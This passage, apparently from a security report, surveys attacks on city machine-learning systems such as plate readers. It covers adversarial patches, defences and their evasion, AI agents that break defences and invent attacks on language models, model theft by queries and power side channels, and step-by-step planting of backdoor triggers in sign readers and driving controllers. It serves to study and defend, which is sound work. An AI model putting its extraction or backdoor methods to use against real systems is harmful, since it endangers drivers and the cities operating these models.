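| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Best defended | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, tiny pictures in 100 classes | 8/255 | Best defended | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
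| ImageNet | 4/255 | Defended ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Defended ResNet-18, a small network | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Best defended, a large network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training works, since ordinary models classify no images correctly under attack. But even the best defended model misclassifies a quarter of the easiest images. The record accuracy is uncertain by a point or two, because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for a model that the ranking lists at 73.10%.

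The table understates how much ordinary accuracy the defences sacrifice, because the best defended models are much larger than the undefended models listed with them. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended models of the same or a closely related design. On average, the defended models lost 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at this budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. If a plate reader lost eight percentage points, a camera that 10,000 cars pass each day would misread 800 more plates a day, even without an attack.

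Bad weather may add to the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary model and three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of degraded image, but an operator on a foggy river would want to test for fog specifically.

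The training also protects only against the kind of change it used. The budgets above allow a faint change to every pixel, whereas a printed patch changes a few pixels drastically. Zhang's traffic-forecasting models had the same weakness. A developer can train on printed patterns instead, but has to guess which ones attackers will use.

### A guarantee from a vote over noisy copies

Robust accuracy is measured against the attacks tried so far, so a better attack can lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

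The best-known defence against faint changes is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the model on all of them and outputs the answer with the most votes. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, every noisy copy shifts by the same small amount. Most of the copies could still have come from the original picture, which limits how many votes the attacker can change.

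Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of votes for the winning answer. Measure the size of a change δ by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. After the attack, the winner's share of the vote is

at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − size of δ ÷ σ )

Here Φ is the standard function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its reverse. The winner keeps its majority as long as this share stays above one half, which gives a guaranteed radius of

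R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose a plate reader makes 10,000 copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25 to each, and reads the third character as an 8 in 9,100 of them. We can then say with 99.9% confidence that the true share of 8s is at least 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. A change of size 0.2 could reduce the share of 8s to 68% at worst, which is still a majority, so the character would still be read as an 8.

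With a radius of 0.32, an attacker who changed every pixel of a 100-by-100 grey picture equally could alter each by only 0.0032, which is less than one brightness level. A sticker that turns 100 black pixels white makes a change of size 10, about thirty times the radius. Smoothing protects against faint digital changes but not against printed patches. Stronger noise widens the radius but makes the plate harder to read.

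### A guarantee from masks

Masking defences assume that the attacker's patch is limited in size, and blank out parts of the picture to remove it. Suppose the patch covers at most 20 by 20 pixels of a 100 by 100 picture. Sixteen masks of 40 by 40 pixels, starting 20 pixels apart in a four-by-four grid, are enough for at least one to hide the whole patch, wherever it is.

The software runs the detector on all sixteen masked copies and reports a person if it finds one in any of them. If the detector would find a pedestrian in every masked copy of the clean picture, no patch of that size can hide that pedestrian, because the mask that covers the patch produces the same copy with or without it. The drawback is that the software also reports a false detection in any one copy.

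Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, with nine that have no proof of robustness. They measured average precision, a score that rewards finding people and penalises false boxes. A patch attack on the detector YOLOv3 cut the score to 32.2%. The certified defences raised it to 68.5% and 69.2%, and the best of the others raised it to 87.4%. The attack took no account of any defence, so the comparison favours the defences without proofs.

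The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches. In the example above, defending against two patches would require 136 mask combinations instead of 16.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the patches are larger or more numerous than the defence assumes, if the model would have been wrong without the attack, or if a flashing light darkens the whole frame. It also fails when the pattern surrounds its target. A single mask that hides all of Kalidasu and Ganapathy's printed rim also hides the number plate, so the guarantee doesn't cover the best-documented attack on a plate reader. It also doesn't cover a car wrapped from end to end.

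### Cleaning pictures, capping strong features and detecting patches

Several defences need less computation but come without proofs. Input cleaning is meant to remove the attack before the model runs. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for small devices at the edge of a network, such as cameras. It cuts the picture into pieces and measures how closely the pixel values in each piece relate to those in neighbouring pieces. An adversarial patch stands out because this relationship is abnormally strong there. The program replaces the most unusual pieces with simplified versions that keep 85% to 90% of the original information.

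On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for cameras and robots, a well-known adversarial patch cut a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 78.6% to 3.1%, and cleaning the pictures raised it to 66.0%. Cleaning took 0.32 seconds per picture, over four times as long as the classifier took. For person detection on larger pictures, it took 1.38 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 18 metres.

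The detection results are weaker than they look. The KU Leuven patch cut the score on one set of pictures to 14.28%, and cleaning restored it to 92.86%. These figures match 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have used as few as 14 examples.

Another defence caps unusually strong features, the intermediate values a network computes in response to edges, shapes and textures. A small patch can outweigh the rest of the picture only by producing very strong features. If features in ordinary pictures rarely exceed 5 and a patch produces 40, a cap of 5 removes most of the patch's influence. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' comparison, one such method, feature norm clipping, kept a ResNet-50 at 59.6% accuracy under the patch, compared with 68.7% for their own cleaning method.

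Attack detectors look for the adversarial patch, then cover it or raise an alarm. Zheng and colleagues found that the detectors that locate patches well don't always protect well. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, was the best at restoring object detection. PAD did well on digital pictures but worse on 540 frames of real printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches. None of these tests used number plates, whose bold characters might also confuse such a detector. False alarms also take up staff time, since someone would have to check 100 pictures a day if a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 daily cars.

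### What happens when the attacker plans for the defence

Adaptive attacks can get around defences such as JPEG compression. Compression discards fine detail, including much of a faint adversarial change, and its rounding leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The attacker therefore runs the real compression when testing a change, but substitutes a smoother function when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws of the noise.

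*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG cleaning and added noise on AI agents that read pictures of web-shop pages. With JPEG cleaning, the agents were 40.0% accurate against an attacker who ignored the defence and 8.3% accurate against one who accounted for it. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both drops are large.

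Zheng and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past many patch defences for person detectors. SAC, which outlines the patch and removes it, was easy to evade. Two defences held up better. They target very strong features or very dense detail, which every strong patch seems to need, so a patch that avoids these properties to evade the defence also becomes much less effective. This is a good argument for capping features, although Zmask, the feature-capping method they tested, offered weak protection to begin with. It raised the average score from 30.7% to 56.7%, while NutNet reached 76.5%.

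They also count PAD and DIFFender as relatively robust, because PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness make gradients hard to compute. Croce and colleagues treat the same features as warning signs, and exclude from their ranking defences that have no usable gradient, rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop for each picture. Such defences often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust.

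The evidence favours those who doubt that these defences hold against an attacker who knows them. DIFFender finds and repairs patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of diffusion-based cleaning collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. They studied the cleaning of whole images, so DIFFender might do better, but surviving one benchmark is weak evidence that it would withstand such an attack. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

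Failures like these are common. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is so routine that researchers seldom consider it worth a paper, and the best-known attack papers each broke between eight and thirteen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why image defences are so easy to break. Simple programs that need little computing power, such as projected gradient descent, find adversarial examples far better than a person could by hand, so an expert only has to adapt the program to each new defence.

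A fair test therefore needs an attack built for the defence being tested. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a survey also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that testers should publish the attack's settings, report accuracy with and without the attack, give competing defences the same attack budget, state how many queries and how much computing the attacker had, and use standard test suites where possible. AutoAttack is a useful minimum, since it improved on almost all the original evaluations in a large study, but it can't replace an attack tailored to the defence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their defence, yet test only existing attacks that ignore it, so their results don't show whether the defence would withstand such an attacker.

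### AI agents that break defences

AI agents can now do part of this testing. Carlini and colleagues gave agents a paper describing a defence, and its code, and asked for images that defeat it. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 51 working versions of real defences, partly because most of the published code no longer ran, and added 24 simplified defences from a training course.

The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Individual models improved quickly on the real defences, from 13% broken by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30% by Claude Opus 4. Both models are now old, so 37% is best read as a minimum. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't prove that its best form is broken, because some of the benchmark's versions may be simplified or poorly tuned.

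Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 earlier methods, and the paper argues that any defence should at least be tested against such automated searches. A city's suppliers can therefore no longer blame a shortage of experts for skipping adaptive tests, and attackers can use agents too.

### Does robust training make other attacks easier?

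Adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, sent unrelated pictures to a model, recorded its confidence scores and trained a copy on them. One of their targets read house numbers from street photographs, a task close to reading number plates. After 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary model was 57.2% accurate, and the best copy of an adversarially trained model was 65.4% accurate. After 50,000 queries, the figures were closer, at 84.3% and 86.8%, and the copy of one adversarially trained model was slightly worse than the copy of the ordinary model.

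These results come from one copying method and three sets of small pictures. Khaled and colleagues computed their attacked pictures in advance, whereas full adversarial training computes new ones in every round. Unlike most models in the public ranking, theirs lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures, which suggests milder training. The effect is therefore plausible but unproven for plate readers. It matters most for a cloud service that returns scores, where limiting queries can reduce the effect.

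Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarially trained models are more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular picture was in the training data (cited in Khaled and colleagues). A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the model give the right answer for every small variation of each training picture, which increases the difference between how it responds to those pictures and to new ones. If so, the leak should be worst where a model has few training pictures and nearly memorises them. A supplier can measure the leak before release, and differential privacy limits it directly.

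### Which defences suit a roadside camera?

A roadside camera has little power to spare and may have several cars in view at once. The Jetson Orin Nano took about 0.07 seconds to run a ResNet-50 on one picture. The times below for masking and smoothing assume this speed for each copy of the picture, with the copies run one after another.

| Defence | Extra time per picture | Protection against an attacker who knows it | Suitable for a roadside camera? |
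|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Partial, for the kinds of change used in training | Yes, after tests in fog and at night |
| Cap on strong features | Little for a simple cap | Some, on limited evidence | Yes, as an addition |
| Input cleaning | 0.3 to 1.4 seconds in *PatchBlock* | Unproven, and similar methods have failed | No |
| Masking with 16 copies | About 1.1 seconds | Guaranteed for one small patch | Only on a server, for doubtful pictures |
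| Smoothing with 10,000 copies | About 12 minutes | Guaranteed for very faint changes | No |

Adversarial training is the best starting point because all its extra computing happens before installation, but small networks benefit least from it. The defended ResNet-18 had 25% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60% for the best large network. A plate reader should lose less accuracy because it only has to distinguish a few dozen characters, not 1,000 kinds of object. The supplier would need to train it on printed patterns as they appear in the camera's images, including those taken with an infrared flash at night.

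A server can run the slower checks, and only on important readings, such as a match with a list of stolen cars. It could run the masked copies or compare the car's make and colour with the registration record, much as a traffic system checks radio reports against cameras. An attacker who knew about the registration check would have to find a false plate number that belongs to a similar car.

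## How can an outsider copy a city's model, and what is the copy good for?

An attacker who wants to plan a way around a defence needs a model to practise on, and suppliers rarely release theirs. The attacker can instead extract a copy by querying the model or getting hold of the device that runs it.

How good the copy has to be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a free plate reader needs accuracy, meaning the copy reads plates correctly. Preparing an adversarial example requires fidelity, meaning the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. Khaled and colleagues credit Matthew Jagielski's group with this distinction. The most ambitious aim is to recover the original model's exact parameters.

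A copy of a city's plate reader can be as accurate as the original and still be a poor guide to where the original fails. Suppose each misreads 50 plates out of 1,000, for 95% accuracy. They agree on all 1,000 plates if they misread the same 50 in the same way, but on only 900 if they have no misread plates in common.

A high-fidelity copy can still differ from the original model in other ways. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) compared many copies of the same target, using tables of data, medical images and text. Copies that matched the target about equally well still differed significantly on other measures, including fairness between groups. A campaigner who copied a city's model to check it for bias could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

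### Solving for the parameters

For simple models, a few answers are enough to calculate every parameter. Imagine a parking app that estimates the probability p that a car park is full. It uses the size of the crowd at a nearby stadium, x₁, in tens of thousands, and the depth of snow, x₂, in centimetres. The model is logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

The attacker wants the two weights and b, a constant called the bias. Rearranging the formula turns each answer into an ordinary linear equation:

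ln( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

| Input sent (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln( p ÷ (1 − p) ) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | about 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | about −2 | w₂ = −2 |

After three queries, the attacker can calculate any other answer the model would give without querying it again. For example, for a crowd of 10,000 and a centimetre of snow, the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.269.

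An outsider can copy a logistic model with d inputs by sending it d + 1 queries, however much data the owner used to train it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied a range of two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test. On Amazon's prediction service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

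They also copied a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, from the service BigML. A tree gives the same confidence score to every input that ends up on the same branch, so the score identifies the branch. They found all the tests in 1,150 queries by changing one input value at a time and watching for a new score.

If the service returns only "full" or "not full", the attacker can search for the point where the answer changes. With one centimetre of snow, the parking model's answer changes at a crowd of 20,000. Each query halves the range that contains that point, so ten queries narrow a range of 40,000 people to about 40. A second search, with no snow, finds that the answer changes at a crowd of zero. From these two points the attacker can work out that the crowd and snow weights are in the ratio 1 to −2, but not how large they are, because weights of 10 and −20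 would produce the same answers.

For two-class models like this, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average when they saw only labels, some 50 times as many as when they saw scores. They needed only 827 when they accepted a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. Hiding the scores slows an attack on a simple model, but 2,050 queries is still a small number for a computer.

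### Training a surrogate for a deep model

A deep network has too many parameters, tangled together in too complicated a way, for this algebra to work on most real models. An attacker can instead train a surrogate. This is ordinary training, except that the target supplies the labels. If f(x) is the target's answer to picture x and g(φ, x) is the surrogate's, the attacker looks for the parameters φ that

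make the average gap between g(φ, x) and f(x), over all the pictures sent, as small as possible

The surrogate learns more from full scores than from labels alone. A reply of 0.91 for "8" and 0.06 for "B" shows that this 8 looks slightly like a B, which the label "8" would not reveal.

An outsider can copy a model using pictures from outside its training data. Khaled and colleagues describe an attack, Copycat CNN, that used public pictures, some of them unrelated to the task, to copy a model that recognises pedestrian crossings. Other attacks start from random noise and train a second network to generate useful queries.

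Well-chosen queries save a lot of money and time. Pictures that the target finds easy reveal little, so attackers look for ones near the boundary between two answers. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes a method by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that proceeds in rounds. After each round of training, the program takes every picture x used so far and adds an altered version,

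new x = x + λ × sign of the gradient of L(φ, x, y)

where L is the surrogate's loss, y is the label that the target gave, and λ is the step size. This is one step of the method for making adversarial examples, used here to find pictures on which the surrogate is likely to change its mind. The attacker sends those to the target and retrains. The collection doubles each time, so 150 pictures become 9,600 after six rounds.

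Query counts from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the task, the attacker's starting data and what the service returns. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) therefore proposes a common threat model and a framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers. The target's training also matters, since adversarially trained models were generally easier to copy in tests by Khaled and colleagues.

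Cryptographers have also recovered the exact parameters of some neural networks from their answers alone, by finding the inputs at which individual units switch on. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods need small or simple networks that calculate with high precision, typically 64 bits per number. Mainstream models tend to use 16 bits, so for now these methods are of little use against a typical camera model.

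### Copying the files from a camera

An attacker who has the device may not need to query the model, because anyone who can read the model file has the exact value of every parameter.

In September 2026, a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a Flock plate-reading camera from above a road and copied nearly everything stored on it. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that the hackers found an encryption key on the device, which unlocked videos of thousands of vehicle detections. The recovered files show that the camera's software detects people, vehicles, plates and bicycles. Much of the most sensitive data stayed encrypted, and Cox does not report that the hackers extracted a usable model.

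Even a fully decrypted camera might not contain the model that reads plates. Cox writes that the cameras send their pictures to Flock's servers, where the company's system "presumably" reads the plates. If so, a thief could get the detector, which is enough to prepare a pattern that hides a car, but not the character reader needed to make the system mistake one plate number for another. *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a former Secret Service cybercrime expert who saw no sign that the theft had compromised the company's cloud network.

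Researchers had warned about these devices earlier. In *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, Gaines lists 45 vulnerabilities in two classes of device used by police, 22 of them with entries in the public register of security flaws. One entry, *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that plate readers with firmware up to version 2.2 store code unencrypted, and rates the severity as low, at 2 out of 10. Flock Safety (2025) replied to Gaines that an attacker would need physical access and intimate knowledge of the hardware. Needing physical access is a real obstacle for an attacker on the internet, but a camera on an unguarded pole is easier to reach than a server in a locked building, and stegan0gram had obtained one less than a year later.

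### Listening to the chip

Even if the files are encrypted, the device must decrypt the parameters to use them, and its electrical activity then depends slightly on their values. An attack that measures such by-products of computation is called a side-channel attack. The time each step takes can reveal the number and size of a network's layers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) adds that another program on the same machine can get information from patterns of memory use. Recovering the parameters usually requires measuring power use or radio emissions.

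The method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption. A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

The chip stores the total in binary and uses more power when more binary digits change. The attacker feeds in known inputs, guesses the weight, and calculates how many digits would change for each input. Suppose the total starts at 0 each time and the inputs are 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 1 gives totals of 1, 11 and 101 in binary, which change one, two and two digits. A weight of 3 gives 11, 1001 and 1111, which change two, two and four. If the power use jumps on the last input, 3 is the better guess. Because each measurement is noisy, the attacker repeats this many times and keeps the guess whose predicted changes correlate best with the power recordings, called traces.

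In 2025 a team published BarraCUDA, an attack of this kind on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker has to hold the device, know the network's design, choose its inputs and place a probe precisely over the chip. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues attacked the newer Jetson Orin Nano with far fewer traces by modelling the power use of a whole group of parallel calculations instead of one. Qaiss and colleagues asked whether such attacks could ever copy a whole trained network. They simulated the measurements so that they could start with perfect recordings and add noise later.

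| Experiment | Target | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | About 15 million, over ten days | Weights from convolutional layers |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | 100,000 to 300,000 for a typical weight | All 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network |
| Qaiss and colleagues, no noise | Simulated 8-layer network | 5,000 | Working copy |
| Qaiss and colleagues, no noise | Simulated 11-layer network | 20,000 | Working copy |
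| Qaiss and colleagues, no noise | Simulated 21-layer network | 200,000 | Not fully recovered, at a computing cost of over $5,000 |
| Qaiss and colleagues, realistic noise | Simulated EfficientNet-B0 | 12.24 million | 34% of first-layer weights exactly right, and under 2% in the second layer |

The last row is the most relevant to a real camera, and it favours the defender. BarraCUDA had done much better on its first two layers, but its network had random weights, and the researchers used the true values of earlier weights when working out later ones. A thief doesn't have those true values, so errors in one layer spoil the calculations for the next.

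Trained networks also resist the attack in ways that encryption does not. They discard information from layer to layer, so deeper layers receive less varied inputs, many of them zero. An attacker can't learn a weight whose input is always zero. Rounding hides some weights too. A 16-bit number between 8 and 16 can only change in steps of about 0.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to 8 gives 8. But if two weights produce the same totals, it usually doesn't matter which one the copy uses. This is why Qaiss and colleagues could build working copies with far fewer traces than they needed to recover exact weights.

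Distance makes the attack even harder. Horvath and colleagues detected emissions related to a language model's weights 100 centimetres from a desktop graphics card, through glass, but they call this part of their work exploratory. Their result does not show that someone on the pavement could copy the model in a camera overhead. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes another way to copy a model from a distance, using a hidden channel in the device's wireless transmissions to send out the parameters. Someone has to build that channel into the device, so the risk comes mainly from whoever makes or services it.

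### Who can question a city's model?

A public prediction service is the easiest target. If a city offers parking or journey-time forecasts through an interface for app developers, an attacker can choose the inputs and collect the answers automatically. At the rate Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon in 2016, 50,000 queries would have cost about $5.

Users of a police plate-reading system can see the cameras' readings, though drivers never do. Cox reports that more than 2,000 organisations could search records from the Flock cameras of one city, Alpharetta in Georgia. A dishonest user at any of them could in principle collect photographs and their readings, but couldn't choose the photographs. An attacker might also subscribe to a commercial plate-reading service and copy its model, hoping that the city uses the same one.

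Saleh and colleagues could train their surrogate model because traffic lights show every decision in public. But someone watching from the kerb cannot easily test rare situations and has to wait for them to occur.

A hacked sensor can give an outsider better access than any of these. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over a device in the field, collects its readings and uses them to query a model on a server. Because the queries come from a real sensor, they look realistic and the server is likely to answer them.

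### What a copy is good for

Tramèr and colleagues list avoiding payment as one motive for copying a model. Anyone who needed more than 1,150 predictions from their BigML tree would have saved money by copying it first. This motive matters more to a company selling a model than to most cities. A copied traffic-forecasting model is also of little use without the live sensor readings it takes as input.

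Evasion is the greater worry for a city. Designing Kalidasu and Ganapathy's printed rim requires the plate reader's weights, but an attacker without them could use a copy of the model instead. An electricity thief with a copy of the utility's theft detector could test false readings on it at home without setting off an alarm.

A side-channel attack that fails halfway through a network can still be useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and trained new ones to replace the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer labelled pictures they needed to match the original's accuracy, and the more often adversarial examples prepared on the copy fooled the original.

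Once attackers have a copy, they can search it for private data without sending the owner thousands more suspicious queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a model that recognised 40 people's faces. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, after which they could reconstruct every face on their own computer. Querying the original directly took about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, half as many as copying the model, but would have taken roughly 800,000 for all 40.

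### What defences cost honest users

A limit of 1,000 queries a day would not affect most users, such as a resident checking for parking, but a surrogate attack that needs 50,000 queries would take 50 days. A navigation company that serves thousands of drivers would need an exemption, and an attacker with 50 accounts could finish in a day. No practical limit protects a model as simple as the parking example, which an attacker can work out from three answers.

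Making a model's outputs coarser does little harm where users only want a rough answer. If the parking app rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, and calculate weights of about 0.85 and −2.2 instead of 1 and −2. The attacker could reduce the error by querying more points. Rounding is worse for people who use the scores, such as an operator who sends every plate reading below 0.9 to a human for checking. Some defences deliberately distort the scores so that a surrogate trained on them is less accurate, but this harms the same people and does little against an attacker who uses only labels.

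In *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, the noise added by training with differential privacy made copies lag further behind the original, but it also made the original less accurate. This makes differential privacy a poor choice for a plate reader unless the city needs the privacy protection anyway.

Query monitoring looks for behaviour that differs from normal use. *FlowGuard* (2026), which concerns the theft of models that detect intruders in energy systems, describes a monitor called PRADA. PRADA measures the distances between one client's queries and raises an alarm if they don't follow the bell curve that natural queries tend to produce. It needs enough queries from the same client to do this, so an attacker can spread queries over many accounts to avoid detection. An honest researcher who sends an unusual batch may also trigger an alarm. Monitoring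 a journey-planning service raises a privacy concern too, because the query log records where people want to go.

A watermark may help a model's owner prove that it was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret pictures, then tries those pictures on a suspected copy. With 20 pictures and ten possible labels, an unrelated model guessing at random would match them all with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. A stolen file keeps the watermark, but a surrogate may not, because the attacker's queries are unlikely to include anything like the secret pictures. The owner also has to find the copy and be able to query it, which is unlikely if a fraudster keeps it on a laptop to prepare evasion attacks. The watermark has almost no effect on honest users, but it is hidden behaviour planted by the owner, so a city should ask for it to be documented.

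Encrypted storage has no downside for drivers and residents beyond the price of the device. The Flock theft suggests that it partly works, since the hackers got into the files whose key they could find, but much of the rest stayed locked. Keeping keys in a separate tamper-resistant chip makes them harder to copy. Measures against side channels, such as shuffling the order of calculations or mixing in random values, can slow the model down. Even small amounts of noise help. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulations, copying an eight-layer network took 5,000 clean traces, about 200,000 with mild noise, and 400,000 with twice as much noise. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, Google's chips for running models on small devices.

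A supplier can also run its most valuable model on a server, so that a thief who takes the camera doesn't get the model. The camera then has to send the server a picture of every passing car, including those of no interest to the police, and a break-in at the server would expose far more people than the theft of one camera.

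## How is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and can it be found?

Keeping a model on the supplier's server protects it from thieves, but it also stops the city from examining the model for a backdoor. The supplier may not know about the backdoor either, because it may have bought its training photographs from another company or started from a model that a stranger had put online.

### Planting a backdoor step by step

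Suppose someone at the company training a sign-reading model wants it to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign has a yellow square on it.

1. They choose the trigger, in this case a yellow square the size of a sticky note.
2. They copy some of the training photographs of stop signs, paste the square onto each copy and change its label to "speed limit".
3. They train the model on the clean and altered photographs together.
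4. They deliver the model. The customer tests it on clean photographs and finds that it works.

The training itself is ordinary. If t is the trigger and z the false label, the program looks for the parameters θ that

make the average of L(θ, x, y) over the clean photographs and L(θ, x + t, z) over the altered ones as small as possible

Unlike a sticker meant for a clean model, t can be any pattern, because the training program finds parameters to suit it.

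A very small model shows why the customer's test fails. Let r be 1 if a sign is red and 0 if not, and let q be 1 if it has a yellow square and 0 if not. The model answers "stop" if its score is above zero. The score is 2r − 1 in the clean version and 2r − 4q − 1 in the backdoored version.

| Sign | r | q | Honest score | Backdoored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 (stop) | 1 (stop) |
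| Speed limit | 0 | 0 | −1 (speed limit) | −1 (speed limit) |
| Stop with a yellow square | 1 | 1 | 1 (stop) | −3 (speed limit) |

In every clean photograph q is 0, so the weight of −4 has no effect and both versions give the same score. The customer could test a million clean photographs without finding a difference. They would have to try a yellow square, and they have no reason to pick that over any other pattern. Even a black-and-white sticker with a five-by-five grid of squares has over 33 million possible designs.

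### BadNets and the yellow sticky note

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this attack on image-recognition networks in *BadNets*. In their scenario, a customer specifies the network's design, sends it away for training, and accepts the trained network if it scores well on photographs the trainer never had. The trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, because the customer would notice the changed design, so the same network has to both recognize images and detect the trigger.

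The first experiment used handwritten digits. A small mark in the corner of the picture made the backdoored network read more than 99% of marked digits as the next digit up. On clean digits, its error rate was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network without the backdoor. The attack worked even when altered pictures made up 10% of the training set.

The researchers then trained a detector on 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note.

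| Model | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall accuracy would probably satisfy a customer, but the accuracy on speed-limit signs might not, since it fell by 12 percentage points in the model with the bomb trigger. A customer who had a model without a backdoor for comparison could have questioned the drop, but someone who outsources training rarely has one.

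In a small street test, the researchers stuck a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. No car was using the model, and the researchers took the note down afterwards.

The backdoor also survived retraining for another task. Developers often download a finished network, keep the early layers that pick out shapes, and retrain only the last few layers on their own pictures. Gu and colleagues did this to a backdoored network, using clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs, slightly better than the 72.7% for a model without the backdoor. With the trigger on the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model without the backdoor. These figures count errors of any kind, so they don't show that the attacker could still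 choose which wrong answer the model gave.

The researchers then strengthened the backdoor by hand. In the US model they had found three groups of neurons (the network's small computing units) that responded only to the trigger. They multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before the Swedish retraining. Accuracy on signs with the trigger dropped to 45.1%, 25 points below a model without the backdoor, which is the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

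### A traffic pattern as the trigger

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, used the speeds and positions of cars as a trigger instead of a picture. They simulated 21 cars on a circular road 230 metres long, where human drivers produce waves of stopping and starting even without an accident. One self-driving car, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, smooths out the waves in about 50 seconds.

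The attacker retrains this controller on 80,000 genuine samples and 800 malicious ones, about 1% of the total. Each malicious sample pairs a plausible traffic situation with a harmful response. Later, an accomplice in the car ahead creates one of these situations by driving at the right speed and distance.

| Attack | Speed of the self-driving car | Speed of the car ahead | Gap | Honest controller | Backdoored controller |
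|---|---|---|---|---|---|
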